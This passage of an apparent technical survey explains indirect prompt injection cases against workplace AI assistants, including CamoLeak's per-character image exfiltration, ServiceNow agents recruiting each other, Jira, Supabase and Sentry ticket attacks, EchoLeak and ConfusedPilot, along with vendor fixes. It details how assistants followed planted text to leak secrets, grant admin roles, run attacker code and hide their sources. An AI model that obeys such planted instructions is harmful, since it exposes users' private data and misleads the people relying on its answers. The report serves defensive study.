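Accounts differ on whether GitLab considers the prompt injection a security fault. CSO Online and Techzine's *Vulnerability in GitLab assistant enabled code theft* reported that it didn't, because altered answers do not directly lead to unauthorised access or code execution. Legit Security's post now says that GitLab acknowledged the prompt injection as a security issue and fixed it along with the HTML fault. The post seems to have changed after publication, since CSO Online quotes sentences that are no longer in it. By 27 May, five days after the post first appeared, TechRepublic's *GitLab Vulnerability 'Highlights the Double-Edged Nature of AI Assistants'* had reported that GitLab confirmed both faults.

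The only patch that Legit Security names changes what the chat window displays. It doesn't keep an outsider's text away from the model. GitLab does record prompt injection as a vulnerability when it exposes data. For example, AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, lists a fault in the version of Duo that works with Amazon Q, through which a crafted issue could reveal project data to unauthorised users. This distinction is practical for a bug tracker, because a leak has a definite fix and a misleading answer may not. It is less useful to a reviewer who merges a harmful change on Duo's advice, because the attacker's code ends up in the project however GitLab classifies the problem.

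### CamoLeak: one signed image per character

In June 2025, a month after publishing the Duo findings, Mayraz found a similar fault in GitHub Copilot Chat, the assistant built into GitHub's website. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* rates it 9.6 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. Like Duo, Copilot read pull request descriptions and worked with the viewer's permissions. Hiding the text was even easier, because GitHub officially supports comments that don't appear on the page. The repository's owner received the usual notification about the pull request, but it didn't show the hidden comment either.

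When a different user asked Copilot to explain the pull request, the hidden text made it recommend a malicious package. Mayraz could also make Copilot fetch the contents of a private repository and put them in a link that leaked them if the user clicked it. The image method from the Duo case failed at first because GitHub lets browsers load images in its pages only from its own domains.

GitHub still lets people show outside images in their project pages, through a proxy called Camo. When someone submits a page with an outside image, GitHub replaces the image's address with a Camo address that carries a cryptographic signature. The browser requests the image from Camo, which checks the signature, fetches the image from the outside server and passes it on. In the Duo attack, the model composed an address that contained the stolen code. Copilot could not compose a valid Camo address in the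 same way because it could not sign a new one.

Mayraz got around this by having GitHub sign the addresses in advance. He prepared one address for every letter and symbol, each leading to an invisible image on his own server, and included the whole set in the hidden text. He also included instructions for Copilot to spell out private content by displaying the matching images in order. Camo fetched one image per character, so Mayraz could read the content from the sequence of requests to his server.

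Camo's signatures worked as designed and prevented anyone from inventing an address during a chat, but each valid address stood for a character, and the model could choose among them. Any outgoing channel that offers a choice can carry data this way, even if someone has approved every option beforehand. To prevent this, the software must either stop a model that has read both an outsider's text and private data from making the choice, or remove the channel.

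By 14 August 2025, GitHub had closed the channel by stopping Copilot Chat from displaying images at all. This went further than its June 2024 fix for Copilot Chat in VS Code, which, according to Willison, blocked images only from untrusted domains. A list of trusted domains would not have stopped CamoLeak, because every image came from GitHub's own domain. Anthropic used a stricter list for Claude's tool for opening web pages, which accepts only exact addresses that the user typed or that a search returned. In *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, Willison (2026) reports that Ayush Paul found a flaw in that design too.

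With images turned off, Copilot's users lose the occasional diagram. As Legit Security describes it, the fix doesn't cover the clickable link that Mayraz used first, and it doesn't stop hidden text from changing which package Copilot recommends.

In the main demonstration, Mayraz obtained a description of an undisclosed security flaw from an issue in a private project. He also had Copilot search the victim's code for a key to Amazon's cloud services and leak the result. *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, dates the first press reports to 8 October 2025 and classifies the case as an incident. Some of its assessments refer to harm that has already happened, although the private repository shown in Legit Security's post belonged to the company itself.

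### Answers that Duo posts in public

Cleaning up links and images protects only answers that stay in the chat panel. A developer can also ask for a review of a merge request by mentioning Duo in a comment, and Duo posts the review where everyone with access to the merge request can read it.

On 1 June 2025, after GitLab had patched the chat panel, rogerace reported a test in which an outsider left a partly invisible comment on a public merge request that linked to a confidential issue. The comment asked Duo to include the titles of linked issues in its review. When an authorised user later requested a review, Duo looked up the title with that user's access and published it. Without the planted comment, Duo mentioned the link but didn't look up the title. GitLab fixed the fault on 12 November and rated its severity 3.5 out of 10 (GitLab, 2025). The attack leaked much less than CamoLeak could,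 but needed no image or outside server.

Two weeks earlier, *Internal Note Leak From Gitlab Duo When Review Merge Request* (rogerace, 2025) had described a leak that, like PixelLeak, involved no attacker. Duo sometimes summarised a project's internal notes in its public reviews, for instance when a note warned that a merge request was malicious. The note's author and the person who requested the review were both allowed to read the note, but the public was not.

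### GitLab's safeguards in 2026

Duo's chat can now make changes as well as answer questions, so an outsider's text could cause it to do more. A June 2026 version of GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* explains that the chat has the user's access, can write to public and private projects, and runs without a sandbox or limits on its network connections. Users must approve each call that writes something. GitLab warns that unless a team restricts the chat's tools, all three conditions for a serious attack are present and security "relies primarily on human approval".

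Requiring approval for writes would not have stopped the theft that Legit Security demonstrated, because Duo read a merge request and displayed an answer, neither of which is a write. The protection against such leaks is still the code that sanitizes the answer before the browser displays it.

GitLab also scans for prompt injection with a detector from the security company HiddenLayer. On GitLab.com, the detector by default logs a suspected attack and lets the request continue, and it blocks requests only if a group's owner changes the setting. GitLab puts tags around untrusted content to keep the model focused on the task. On its page about GitLab Duo's prompt guardrails, GitLab acknowledges that such measures "do not eliminate all vulnerabilities".

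GitLab isolates automated jobs, which it calls flows, more strongly by running them in a sandbox that limits outside connections, but nobody approves their actions. Intruder's *CVE-2026-18252* (2026) describes an August 2026 flaw that let a user with the developer role run commands in a build job, because a Claude agent took its configuration from a source the user controlled.

For code reviews, GitLab recommends splitting the work between two agents. One reads the merge request and prepares notes, and the other posts a comment based on those notes without seeing the original text. The agent that reads can't post, so a planted instruction can't make it publish a secret directly. But an outsider who controls what goes into the notes can still influence the comment. If the reading agent has access to private files, its notes can include their contents, and the posting agent can't detect that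 the contents are private. In its diagram of the design, GitLab acknowledges that an attack may leave the analysis "degraded or broken".

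## Customer tickets read by staff assistants: ServiceNow, Jira and Supabase

ServiceNow, whose software runs the help desks of many large companies, divides work among specialised AI agents in its Now Assist product, much as GitLab recommends for code reviews. One agent sorts tickets and another edits records. This division gives little protection, because an agent that has read a ticket can call other agents on its team.

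Ticket trackers carry text from people with few permissions to people with many. A customer or junior employee describes a problem, and someone with access to internal records reads the description and replies. The author can usually read those replies. If an assistant can write to the ticket, an attacker who filed it can get data out through a reply, without needing an image address or a public pull request.

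### ServiceNow agents that recruit each other

In AdExchanger's example of how ServiceNow's agents are meant to cooperate, one reads a support ticket, another looks through customer records and a third updates the system. ServiceNow's agent discovery feature lets an agent that can't finish a task alone get help from others without anyone arranging it in advance.

Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which sells security monitoring for business software, found that agent discovery depends on three conditions, all of which hold by default. The language model must support discovery, as both models on offer at the time did. The agents must be on the same team, and ServiceNow automatically groups agents that a company deploys to the same chat channel. Each agent must also have a "discoverable" setting, which ServiceNow turns on when someone publishes the agent. During a run, one background component hands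 out tasks, and another, the Orchestrator, searches the team for the agent best suited to each.

For his test, Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. One could read and categorise incident tickets, and the other could read, create and update many kinds of records. He also set up an ordinary user who could file tickets but not read other people's. This user filed a ticket and wrote in its description that any agent reading it should copy the text of a restricted ticket into this one, and should find other agents if it couldn't do so alone.

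When the administrator had the first agent work on the ticket, the agents copied the restricted text into the ticket, where the ordinary user could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. The access rules allowed the copying because, by default, Now Assist agents run with the permissions of the person who started the conversation.

Costello calls this second-order prompt injection, but it is the same thing as indirect prompt injection. The recruiting is the new part. If T(a) stands for the tools of agent a, and ∪ means "everything in any of these", then:

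- tools within reach of the run = T(agent 1) ∪ T(agent 2) ∪ … ∪ T(agent n)

The list includes every discoverable agent on the team. With agent discovery, each additional agent can only expand what a run may do, up to the limit of the viewer's permissions, whereas under the strict rule each additional author can only reduce it. An administrator who inspects the ticket-sorting agent by itself will find nothing dangerous, and may not know that a colleague has since published an agent that can edit records or send email.

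In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email out the contents of records. Granting the role is more serious because the new administrator can come back later without needing the assistant, whereas copying a ticket exposes only that ticket.

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. Costello partly agrees. He told The Hacker News (2025), which reported the finding that November, that it "isn't a bug in the AI" but a result of default settings. ServiceNow can reasonably say that it intended agents to help each other, but it can hardly have intended an ordinary user to read a ticket they don't have permission to see. Since the grouping happens automatically, often without the customer noticing, ServiceNow shares responsibility for the result, as GitHub does for its permissive default.

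AppOmni recommends supervised mode for any tool that changes records or sends email, so that the user reviews each action first. It found that the attacks succeed only when the tools run without this review. One setting, off by default, cancels supervision for all of an agent's tools if any of them is autonomous. AppOmni also advises customers to create a separate team of agents for each task. A ticket-sorting agent then couldn't recruit an agent that edits records, but it also couldn't get help with an unusual request, which is what discovery is for.

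### A customer's ticket in Jira

Costello's attacker needed an account inside the company, but Jira Service Management, Atlassian's help desk product, also accepts tickets from customers and partners through a web portal. Atlassian launched an MCP server in May 2025 so that AI assistants could work with Jira and Confluence, Atlassian's wiki, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks*.

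A month later, *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025), from the network security company Cato Networks, described an attack by an outside customer. The customer submitted a ticket containing planted instructions, and a support engineer asked an assistant running Claude Sonnet to process it through Atlassian's MCP server. The assistant used the engineer's access to collect internal data from Jira and wrote the data into the ticket, where the customer could read it. The customer never contacted the MCP server. Cato published a video showing that the attack is possible, but no success rate.

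Atlassian had advertised its server as keeping data within the user's permissions, in a description quoted in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Willison, 2025). In a narrow sense the server did so here, because the engineer had permission to read the internal records and write to the ticket. GitHub's server also stayed within the user's permissions in this narrow sense in Invariant Labs' demonstration.

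Waizel and colleagues also imagine an attack that installs malware. Someone takes over a partner's email account and files a feature request containing instructions for the assistant. When a product manager answers it with an automatic reply, those instructions make the assistant comment on every open issue with a link to a fake Confluence page. A tester opens the link the next day, and the page installs the malware. They did not carry out this attack, but it shows a weakness in filters that check only which account posted a comment. The assistant posts with an employee's access, so such a filter would trust its comments even though they came from an outsider's instructions.

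Cato suggests a rule to block or flag MCP calls that create, add or edit anything, and sells a product that can enforce it. Blocking those calls would have stopped both attacks. The engineer could still ask for a summary of a ticket, but the assistant could no longer post replies, one of the uses Atlassian promotes. Atlassian warns customers that models are "highly susceptible to unexpected instructions".

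Text in Jira can also reach tools outside the help desk. In August 2025, Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs showed that planted text arriving through a Jira MCP server could compromise the coding assistant Cursor, according to Snyk Labs (2025).

### Row-level security and the role that skips it

A mid-2025 demonstration by the security company General Analysis also used Cursor, this time connected to a Supabase database. Supabase provides web and phone apps with databases built on the open-source system PostgreSQL. Many customers' data is often stored in the same table, so developers use row-level security to stop customers from accessing each other's data.

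Row-level security attaches a rule to a table, and the database applies the rule to each row before returning or changing it. For a table of support messages, the rule might let customers read only the rows that carry their own customer number. A customer who asks for the entire table then gets only their own messages, even if the app's programmer forgot to add a filter. The result depends on the role, which is the database account that runs the query. Supabase has a role called service_role that skips these rules, which is useful for trusted programs that need everyone's data.

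General Analysis built a small support system with one table for tickets, one for messages and one for integration tokens, the keys that connect the company to other services. Tansive explains that customers should never see these tokens. The attacker, posing as a customer, added a message to a ticket with instructions to read the token table and post its contents as a new message on the ticket. When a developer asked Cursor to list the latest tickets, Cursor read the attacker's message and followed the instructions. The attacker could then read the tokens by opening the ticket.

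*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) quotes General Analysis's explanation that Cursor ran all of these queries under service_role. If the attacker had queried the database for the tokens directly, row-level security could have blocked the query.

That September, Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that its MCP server does not bypass row-level security, which remains "fully enforced". It also acknowledged that the server in the demonstration ran with higher privileges. Both statements are correct, but the first would not help a company whose tokens had leaked, because a role exempt from row-level security gets the same rows whether or not the rules are switched on.

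Supabase also planned a version of the server that would follow a project's existing row-level rules. If the assistant opened each ticket under the role of the customer who filed it, the database itself would enforce the strict rule's limit on rights, with the usual drawback for the employee.

### What Supabase's mitigations stop

Supabase wrapped query results in warnings against following any commands the results contained. It tested the wrapper on weaker models, which are easier to mislead, to make sure they didn't follow such commands. It also experimented with classifiers that detect dangerous content. Supabase concluded that these measures lowered the risk but didn't remove it.

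Read-only mode works better because it doesn't depend on the model. The server runs queries as a database user that cannot write, and turns off its other tools for making changes. In the General Analysis demonstration, this would have stopped Cursor from posting the tokens to the ticket. Cursor could still have read them, though, and another connected tool could have sent them out. An assistant in read-only mode also can't answer a ticket or mark it as solved. Supabase recommends the mode, but developers must turn it on themselves.

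Two of Supabase's other controls would not have helped. A developer can limit the server to one project, but the messages and the tokens were in the same database. A developer can also turn off groups of tools, but according to Supabase, the group needed to read tickets includes the tool that runs any SQL query.

Supabase also advises users to keep approving each tool call by hand, though it warns that they will tire of this and that part of a call may be off screen.

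In 2025, Supabase's main advice to developers was to never connect an assistant to production data (the live data of real customers) and to use test databases or disguised data instead. This is sound advice for writing software and has few drawbacks. But a support ticket is production data, so an assistant kept away from production data can't help with one. Supabase also admits that many people who build apps with AI have no separate test database. It suggests CaMeL for anyone who runs the whole system, including the model. CaMeL is a design that keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the actions.

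By October 2026 the advice was less strict. A later version of the instructions, published as Snap's *Supabase MCP Server*, allows connecting to production data when the task requires it, using read-only mode and the narrowest query that will do. Automated monitoring jobs, which nobody watches, must be read-only and must stop and report a recommendation when a change seems necessary. For other sessions, the server can ask for confirmation before it runs destructive SQL. Confirmation could help in cases like the vendor's demonstration in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI agent closes ticket, drops a production table*, which used a ticket from Linear, another tracker. It probably wouldn't have stopped the token theft, which involved reading one table and adding a row to another.

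### Fake errors sent to Sentry

An outsider needs even less access to reach an assistant through an error tracker. Sentry collects crash reports from apps and websites. Many of those crashes happen in visitors' browsers, so the code of each website that uses Sentry includes a public key. Anyone can use the key to send a report to the site's Sentry project, but not to read anything.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (June 2026) described an attack that uses such a key to send a false crash report. The report contained a section laid out like Sentry's own advice on fixing an error. When a developer asked a coding agent to deal with open errors, the agent fetched the report through Sentry's MCP server, treated the section as genuine advice and ran the attacker's program on the developer's computer. The program had the developer's permissions, so it could reach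 passwords, cloud keys and the addresses of private repositories. It could also send the data over the network itself, whereas in the other cases the attacker had to get data out through something the assistant wrote.

Tenet Security reports an 85% success rate in controlled tests against Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. The agents ran the program even when told to ignore untrusted data. Tenet also says that more than 100 agents acted on its planted errors, and that it confirmed runs at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. That is stronger evidence than a test on the researchers' own accounts, although Tenet sells a product to prevent such attacks. Its count of 2,388 exposed organisations is weaker evidence, because a public key shows only that strangers can send errors to a company, not that anyone there has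 connected an agent to read them.

Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix the cause, which it called "technically not defensible". It added a filter for one specific piece of text from the attack, which an attacker can avoid by rewording the report. Sentry is right that it can't reliably tell a false report from a real one, since a real crash report can contain almost any text. But it could mark which parts of a report came from outside, so that software around the agent could refuse to run commands from those parts.

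### Three leaks from one Salesforce form

Salesforce sells software for managing customer relationships, and its AI agents are called Agentforce. Many companies put a Salesforce form on their website where potential customers can leave their details. Three times in about a year, security companies submitted instructions through these forms and got customer data out of Agentforce.

Noma Security published its attack in September 2025. Salesforce responded by blocking agents from sending output to untrusted web addresses, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. In April 2026 Capsule Security extracted the data by email instead, as Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports. Salesforce then began requiring human confirmation by default for agents' email actions, according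 to Claw Times.

That September, Zenity Labs found a third way to get data out, through DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses (Poireault, 2026, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*). Looking up a name is enough to leak data, because the name can contain the data and the request reaches whoever runs the domain's name server. *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) reports that the theft required no click from an employee, and that the same weakness let an outsider post phishing messages in a company's Slack through Agentforce. Salesforce has fixed this weakness too.

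Like GitLab's patch, each fix blocked only the route that the latest researchers had used to get data out. Microsoft had a similar problem with a form connected to Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. Claw Times reports that a January 2026 patch did not fully stop the data leaks.

### The attack that had victims

Attackers have exploited one support assistant on a large scale without planting any text. At the end of May 2026, instructions spread on Telegram for getting Meta's AI support assistant to add a new email address to someone else's account during a password reset. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that attackers briefly defaced the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official. Meta later told the state of Maine that attackers had probably taken over 20,225 accounts (Roth, *Hackers likely hijacked over 20,000 Instagram accounts with Meta's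 AI chatbot*).

This was the same problem as in the salary case, on a larger scale, and Meta blamed a bug. Ordinary code could have prevented it, as with Quarkslab's medical assistant. In this case, the code could have checked that the person asking already controlled the account.

The ServiceNow, Jira and Supabase attacks were all demonstrations, and Supabase said in September 2025 that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. But a company may not recognise such an attack afterwards because, as Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* points out, every entry in the audit log has the employee's name on it.

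| Case | Author | Viewer | Permissions used | Action | Exit channel | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow Now Assist | Ordinary user | Administrator | The administrator's | Recruits another agent to copy a restricted ticket | The author's own ticket | Demonstration |
| Jira Service Management | Outside customer | Support engineer | The engineer's | Collects internal data | The customer's ticket | Demonstration |
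| Supabase with Cursor | Customer | Developer | A role exempt from row-level security | Reads the token table | A new message on the ticket | Demonstration |
| Sentry | Anyone with the public key | Developer | The developer's, on their own computer | Runs a program | The computer's network connection | Researchers' test, with runs at real organisations |
| Meta's support assistant | The attacker | The attacker | The assistant's own | Adds an email address to an account | None needed | Exploited |

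### Why a help desk can't filter out its customers

An author filter like the one proposed for GitHub's MCP server would leave a customer help desk's assistant with almost nothing to read, because customers' tickets come from outsiders. A software project can still get some use from an assistant that sees only text by trusted contributors. Sentry has no account to check, because its public key identifies the project that receives an error, not the person who sent it.

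Accepting tickets only from verified customers would keep out strangers, but it would not stop a hostile customer or someone who had taken over a genuine account, like the partner's in Cato's scenario. A ticket may also contain text from people other than the customer who opened it. In a training exercise by Bishop Fox, a permissions flaw lets one customer add notes to another's ticket. A filter that checked only who opened the ticket would let those notes through.

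A help desk therefore has to limit what the assistant can do once it has read a ticket. To summarise a ticket for an employee, the assistant needs only that ticket and no tools for making changes, provided the chat window blocks outside images. To draft a reply, it could use the customer's own records and the public help pages, which the customer is already allowed to read. But it couldn't search other customers' tickets for the same fault or consult the engineers' internal notes, two places where support staff often find the answer.

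## Shared channels, wikis and documents: Slack AI and Microsoft 365 Copilot

A help desk can limit its assistant to one ticket, but a workplace search assistant is useful because it searches many sources. Slack AI, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Notion AI and Atlassian's Rovo answer an employee's question by searching the messages, files and pages that the employee is allowed to read and combining what they find. A single answer can draw on text written by a stranger, an intern and the head of finance.

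### How permission-aware retrieval works

These assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up relevant passages and gives them to the model together with the question. Going by Microsoft's documentation for Copilot and the general description that RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) give in *ConfusedPilot*, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. Ahead of time, the software splits documents into passages. It converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that comes out similar for passages with similar meanings, and stores the vectors in an index.
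2. When the viewer asks a question, the software converts it in the same way and looks for passages that are close to it in meaning or share its words.
3. It discards every passage that the viewer has no permission to open.
4. It ranks the rest. Microsoft's ranking also takes into account whom the viewer works with.
5. It adds the best passages to the question and sends everything to the model as one prompt.
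6. The model writes an answer, and the software checks it before displaying it, usually with links to the sources.

The third step protects confidentiality. If D(x) again stands for the people who may read x, and the prompt contains passages 1 to k, then the software ensures that:

- viewer ∈ D(passage 1) ∩ … ∩ D(passage k)

The sign ∈ means "is one of". When only the viewer sees the answer, this is the strict rule about recipients, and it prevents the salary case from the first section.

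These steps don't apply the strict rule about rights. The software checks whether the viewer may read a page, but not whether the page's author should influence an answer built from the viewer's private files. Adding that check would have the strict rule's usual drawback of blocking useful answers. For example, a manager who asks how much leave an employee has left needs an answer based on both the public leave policy and the private absence record, but whoever wrote the policy probably can't open the record.

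The confidentiality check can fail when the software's copy of the permissions is out of date. For content from most connected products, Copilot used to update that copy about once a day, according to Microsoft's *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025). Someone who lost access to a project in the morning could still have received answers from its files that afternoon. Microsoft has since made the updates more frequent.

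### Slack AI: a public message and a private key

PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attack from August 2024 that required only an ordinary account in a company's Slack workspace. A developer kept an API key, which works like a password for programs, in a private channel that nobody else could open. The attacker created a public channel with no other members and posted a message that mentioned the service the key was for and contained instructions for Slack AI.

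When the developer asked Slack AI for the key, the search found both messages, because every workspace member can read its public channels, including those they have never joined. Slack AI followed the attacker's instructions and replied with a fake error and a link for logging in again. The link's address contained the key, so clicking the link would send the key to the attacker, who had never seen the private channel.

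The developer would have had trouble working out what happened. Slack AI cited only the private message as its source, and the attacker's message didn't appear on the first page of ordinary search results.

PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI products, reported the problem on 14 August. Five days later, Slack called the evidence insufficient and said it was "intended behavior" that all members can search public channels. Slack was right about who can read public messages, but PromptArmor's complaint was that a public message could control what happened to a private one. Slack (2024) released a patch on 20 August, the day PromptArmor published, without explaining what it had changed. It said the attack worked only in "very limited and specific circumstances" and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

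The attacker needed an account in the workspace, which limited the attack. But on the day of PromptArmor's report, Slack AI also began using uploaded files and connected Google Drive documents in its answers. An outsider without an account could then have put the instructions in a PDF that an employee might upload. PromptArmor considered this highly likely to work, but had done its testing before the change.

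### EchoLeak: an outsider's email among internal files

Microsoft 365 Copilot searches the user's mailbox along with internal documents and chats, so anyone who knows an employee's email address can add text to what it searches. Aim Labs, the research group at Aim Security, used this in an attack called EchoLeak, which it disclosed in June 2025.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes an attack in which an outsider sends an employee an email that looks like ordinary office guidance. When the employee later asks Copilot about a work topic, Copilot's search retrieves the email. Instructions in the email make Copilot pick the most sensitive information in the prompt and put it in the address of an image, which the employee's browser then loads. The employee doesn't have to click anything, but must ask a question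 that matches the email. Aim Labs made a match more likely by covering many common office topics in one long email, because the software would split it into passages that could each match a different question.

The attack got past three defences:

- A classifier screened incoming text for planted instructions. It missed these because they seemed to address the human recipient.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it didn't recognise every way of writing a link.
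- The browser could load images only from approved addresses. One of these belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch content from elsewhere, much as GitHub's image proxy did in CamoLeak.

The email also asked for confidentiality, and Copilot duly left it out of the sources.

Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that an outsider's instructions make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Hardy called the same problem the "confused deputy".

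Microsoft rated the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high), according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). One difference is that Microsoft recorded a low impact on integrity and the database recorded none. On the severity scale, integrity concerns whether an attacker can alter data, but in the sense used in earlier sections, it failed as soon as an outsider's email determined what went into the answer.

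According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside emails separate from internal documents in the prompt, and basing access on where text came from. They acknowledge that Copilot might then ignore some relevant information.

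Aim's accounts differ on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to his knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack, but the FAQ on Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* page mentions an option to make Copilot ignore external emails. That option would have kept the planted email out of the prompt, but it would also have prevented Copilot from telling a salesperson what a customer had written.

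### ConfusedPilot: a colleague's false report

RoyChowdhury and colleagues, from the University of Texas at Austin and the security company Symmetry Systems, studied an attack meant to change an assistant's answer instead of stealing data, so it needs no way to send data out. In their example, Alice, a regional manager at a fictional clothing company, writes a report showing that sales are rising. Eve, who works under her, shares a false report that sales are falling. Bob, a director, asks Copilot about sales before deciding whether to expand.

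When Eve's report simply gave false figures, Copilot presented both sets of figures with links to both documents. When she added a statement that her report overrode all others, Copilot gave only her figures. When she also added a request for privacy, Copilot left out the link to her report. Marking the report as confidential made Copilot refuse to answer, even though Alice's report was still available.

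To measure how quickly this happened, the researchers filled a SharePoint drive with 100 to 500 genuine documents on a topic, generated from a public question-answering dataset. They added planted documents equal to 1% or 10% of that number, then asked Copilot the same question repeatedly until its answer changed.

| Effect of the planted documents | Delay with 100 genuine and 1 planted | Delay with 500 genuine and 50 planted |
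|---|---|---|
| Copilot ignores the genuine documents | 74 seconds | 406 seconds |
| Copilot omits the source | 213 seconds | 687 seconds |
| Copilot refuses to answer | 284 seconds | 712 seconds |

Copilot kept using a planted document for about 42 seconds after the attacker deleted it, or 74 seconds if the attacker deleted only the false text and kept the document. Information from a deleted genuine document remained available for almost three minutes, which matters if someone shares a confidential file by mistake and quickly removes it.

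These windows are short, so an attacker would need Bob to happen to ask at the right moment. The false information could last much longer if Bob copied Copilot's answer into his own plan. The index would then contain the false figures in a document by a trusted director, which a filter on authors would let through. The figures would remain there even if Eve deleted her own document.

The experiments show that one employee's document can displace another's, but the researchers measured delays, not how often the attack succeeds, and they tested the 2024 version of Copilot. They report on the *ConfusedPilot* project page that they saw the problem in other RAG systems too, and they blame it mainly on poor access control and data security. That seems too hard on the customers, because Eve needed only permission to share a report with her colleagues, which most employees must have to do their jobs.

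The strict rule wouldn't stop Eve either, because she is allowed to tell Bob that sales are falling. But if she emailed him the false figures, he would know they came from her.

### Notion and Confluence

In January 2026, PromptArmor's *Notion AI* described a leak from Notion, a product that combines a wiki with documents and databases. A user uploaded a job applicant's CV containing hidden text and asked Notion AI to update a hiring tracker. The assistant added an image whose address contained the tracker's contents. By the time Notion asked the user to approve the outside address, it had saved the edit and the browser had requested the image. The attacker therefore received salary expectations and comments on candidates whether or not the user approved.

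PromptArmor reported this on 24 December 2025 through HackerOne, which closed the report as not applicable five days later. Notion's team learned of it when PromptArmor published on 7 January, and had a fix running that night. PromptArmor's was the second such demonstration in four months. In September 2025, Abi Raghuram used a PDF with hidden text to make Notion's agent send a client list out through its web search tool, as Willison reports in *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents*.

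Atlassian was slower with its assistant Rovo, which searches the Confluence wiki and the Jira tracker. In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, from August 2026, a user uploads a guide containing hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo collects tickets and Confluence pages, adds their contents to the attacker's web address and opens it without asking for approval. The attack worked even with web search turned off for the whole organisation, because that setting didn't remove Rovo's tool for opening addresses. According to PromptArmor, Atlassian acknowledged the report in May but then stopped replying. The Hacker News (2026) could not confirm a fix as of 8 August. A post on Atlassian's community site, *Can Rovo Be Tricked by Malicious Files?*, gives "No" as the short answer.

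Atlassian did fix another route to the same data on 8 July. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) showed that one click on an attacker's link could open Rovo and run a prefilled request that searched Confluence with the victim's permissions and sent out the results. Rovo received the attacker's text as the victim's own request, so even a perfect record of who wrote each wiki page would not have helped.

None of these tests planted the instructions in a wiki page. PromptArmor names a Notion page as a possible source, and for Rovo it lists support tickets and connected products. These sources are plausible, since the Slack and Copilot attacks used shared messages and documents. In Notion, planting instructions in a page might even be easier than planting them in an upload, because Notion scans uploads for malicious instructions but, according to PromptArmor, doesn't appear to scan pages.

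### Pages with many authors, or none left

A Slack message has one author, but a wiki page may have dozens. Companies often let most employees edit most pages so that whoever notices a mistake can correct it. A page created by the head of IT may therefore contain a line that an intern added. A filter that checks only who created the page would accept that line, while one that requires everyone with editing rights to be trusted would reject nearly the whole wiki. To avoid both errors, the software would have to record who wrote each sentence and keep that record when it splits the page into passages.

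Former employees have no permissions, so under the strict rule an assistant that read a page written by one could do nothing afterwards. A company could instead use the permissions the author had when writing the page, but colleagues may have edited it since, and even if they haven't, its instructions may be out of date.

A person who opens an old page can usually see when it last changed and who changed it. An assistant's answer combines that page with newer ones, so the reader has to depend on its citations, which are unreliable. Slack AI did not cite the attacker's channel in PromptArmor's demonstration of key theft, but did cite it in a phishing test. In one of RoyChowdhury and colleagues' examples, Copilot attributed Eve's figures to Alice.

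The retrieval software selects the passages that go into the prompt, so it could list all of them without involving the model. The lists would be long and include passages that didn't affect the answer. But the developer in the Slack case would at least have seen an unfamiliar channel among the sources.

### Excluding and ranking sources

Administrators can stop these assistants from using some sources. Slack lets them exclude files from answers, and Notion lets them turn off web search and restrict connected products. Rovo's controls apply to whole apps and, on the Enterprise plan, to groups of users. Microsoft lets them exclude up to 1,000 web domains from Copilot's answers, according to its *Domain exclusion for web grounding* (2026).

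Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* describes a setting that keeps a chosen site out of Copilot's searches without changing who can open its files. Microsoft designed it for sites that too many people can read, but a company could also use it for sites that too many people can edit. Copilot can still find files that the user owns or has recently used, and it can still summarise a document the user has open. On a site with more than 500,000 items, the change can take over a week to apply. Microsoft warns that overusing the setting leads to incomplete or inaccurate answers, because Copilot has less to work from.

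Since mid-2026, administrators have also been able to mark SharePoint sites as authoritative, which gives their content priority in Copilot's answers and search results. Microsoft (2026) says the setting is off by default and suggests it for sites such as HR and legal. It would help with outdated pages, since the current leave policy on the HR site would rank above an old copy on a team's site.

Marking a site as authoritative is weaker against a deliberate attack, because anyone who can edit the site gets the higher ranking for their own text. A company should therefore mark only sites with few editors. An attack can also succeed without a high rank. EchoLeak's email only had to be among the passages that Copilot retrieved, and an attacker can choose a topic that no authoritative site covers.

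## The Cline compromise and AI agents in build pipelines

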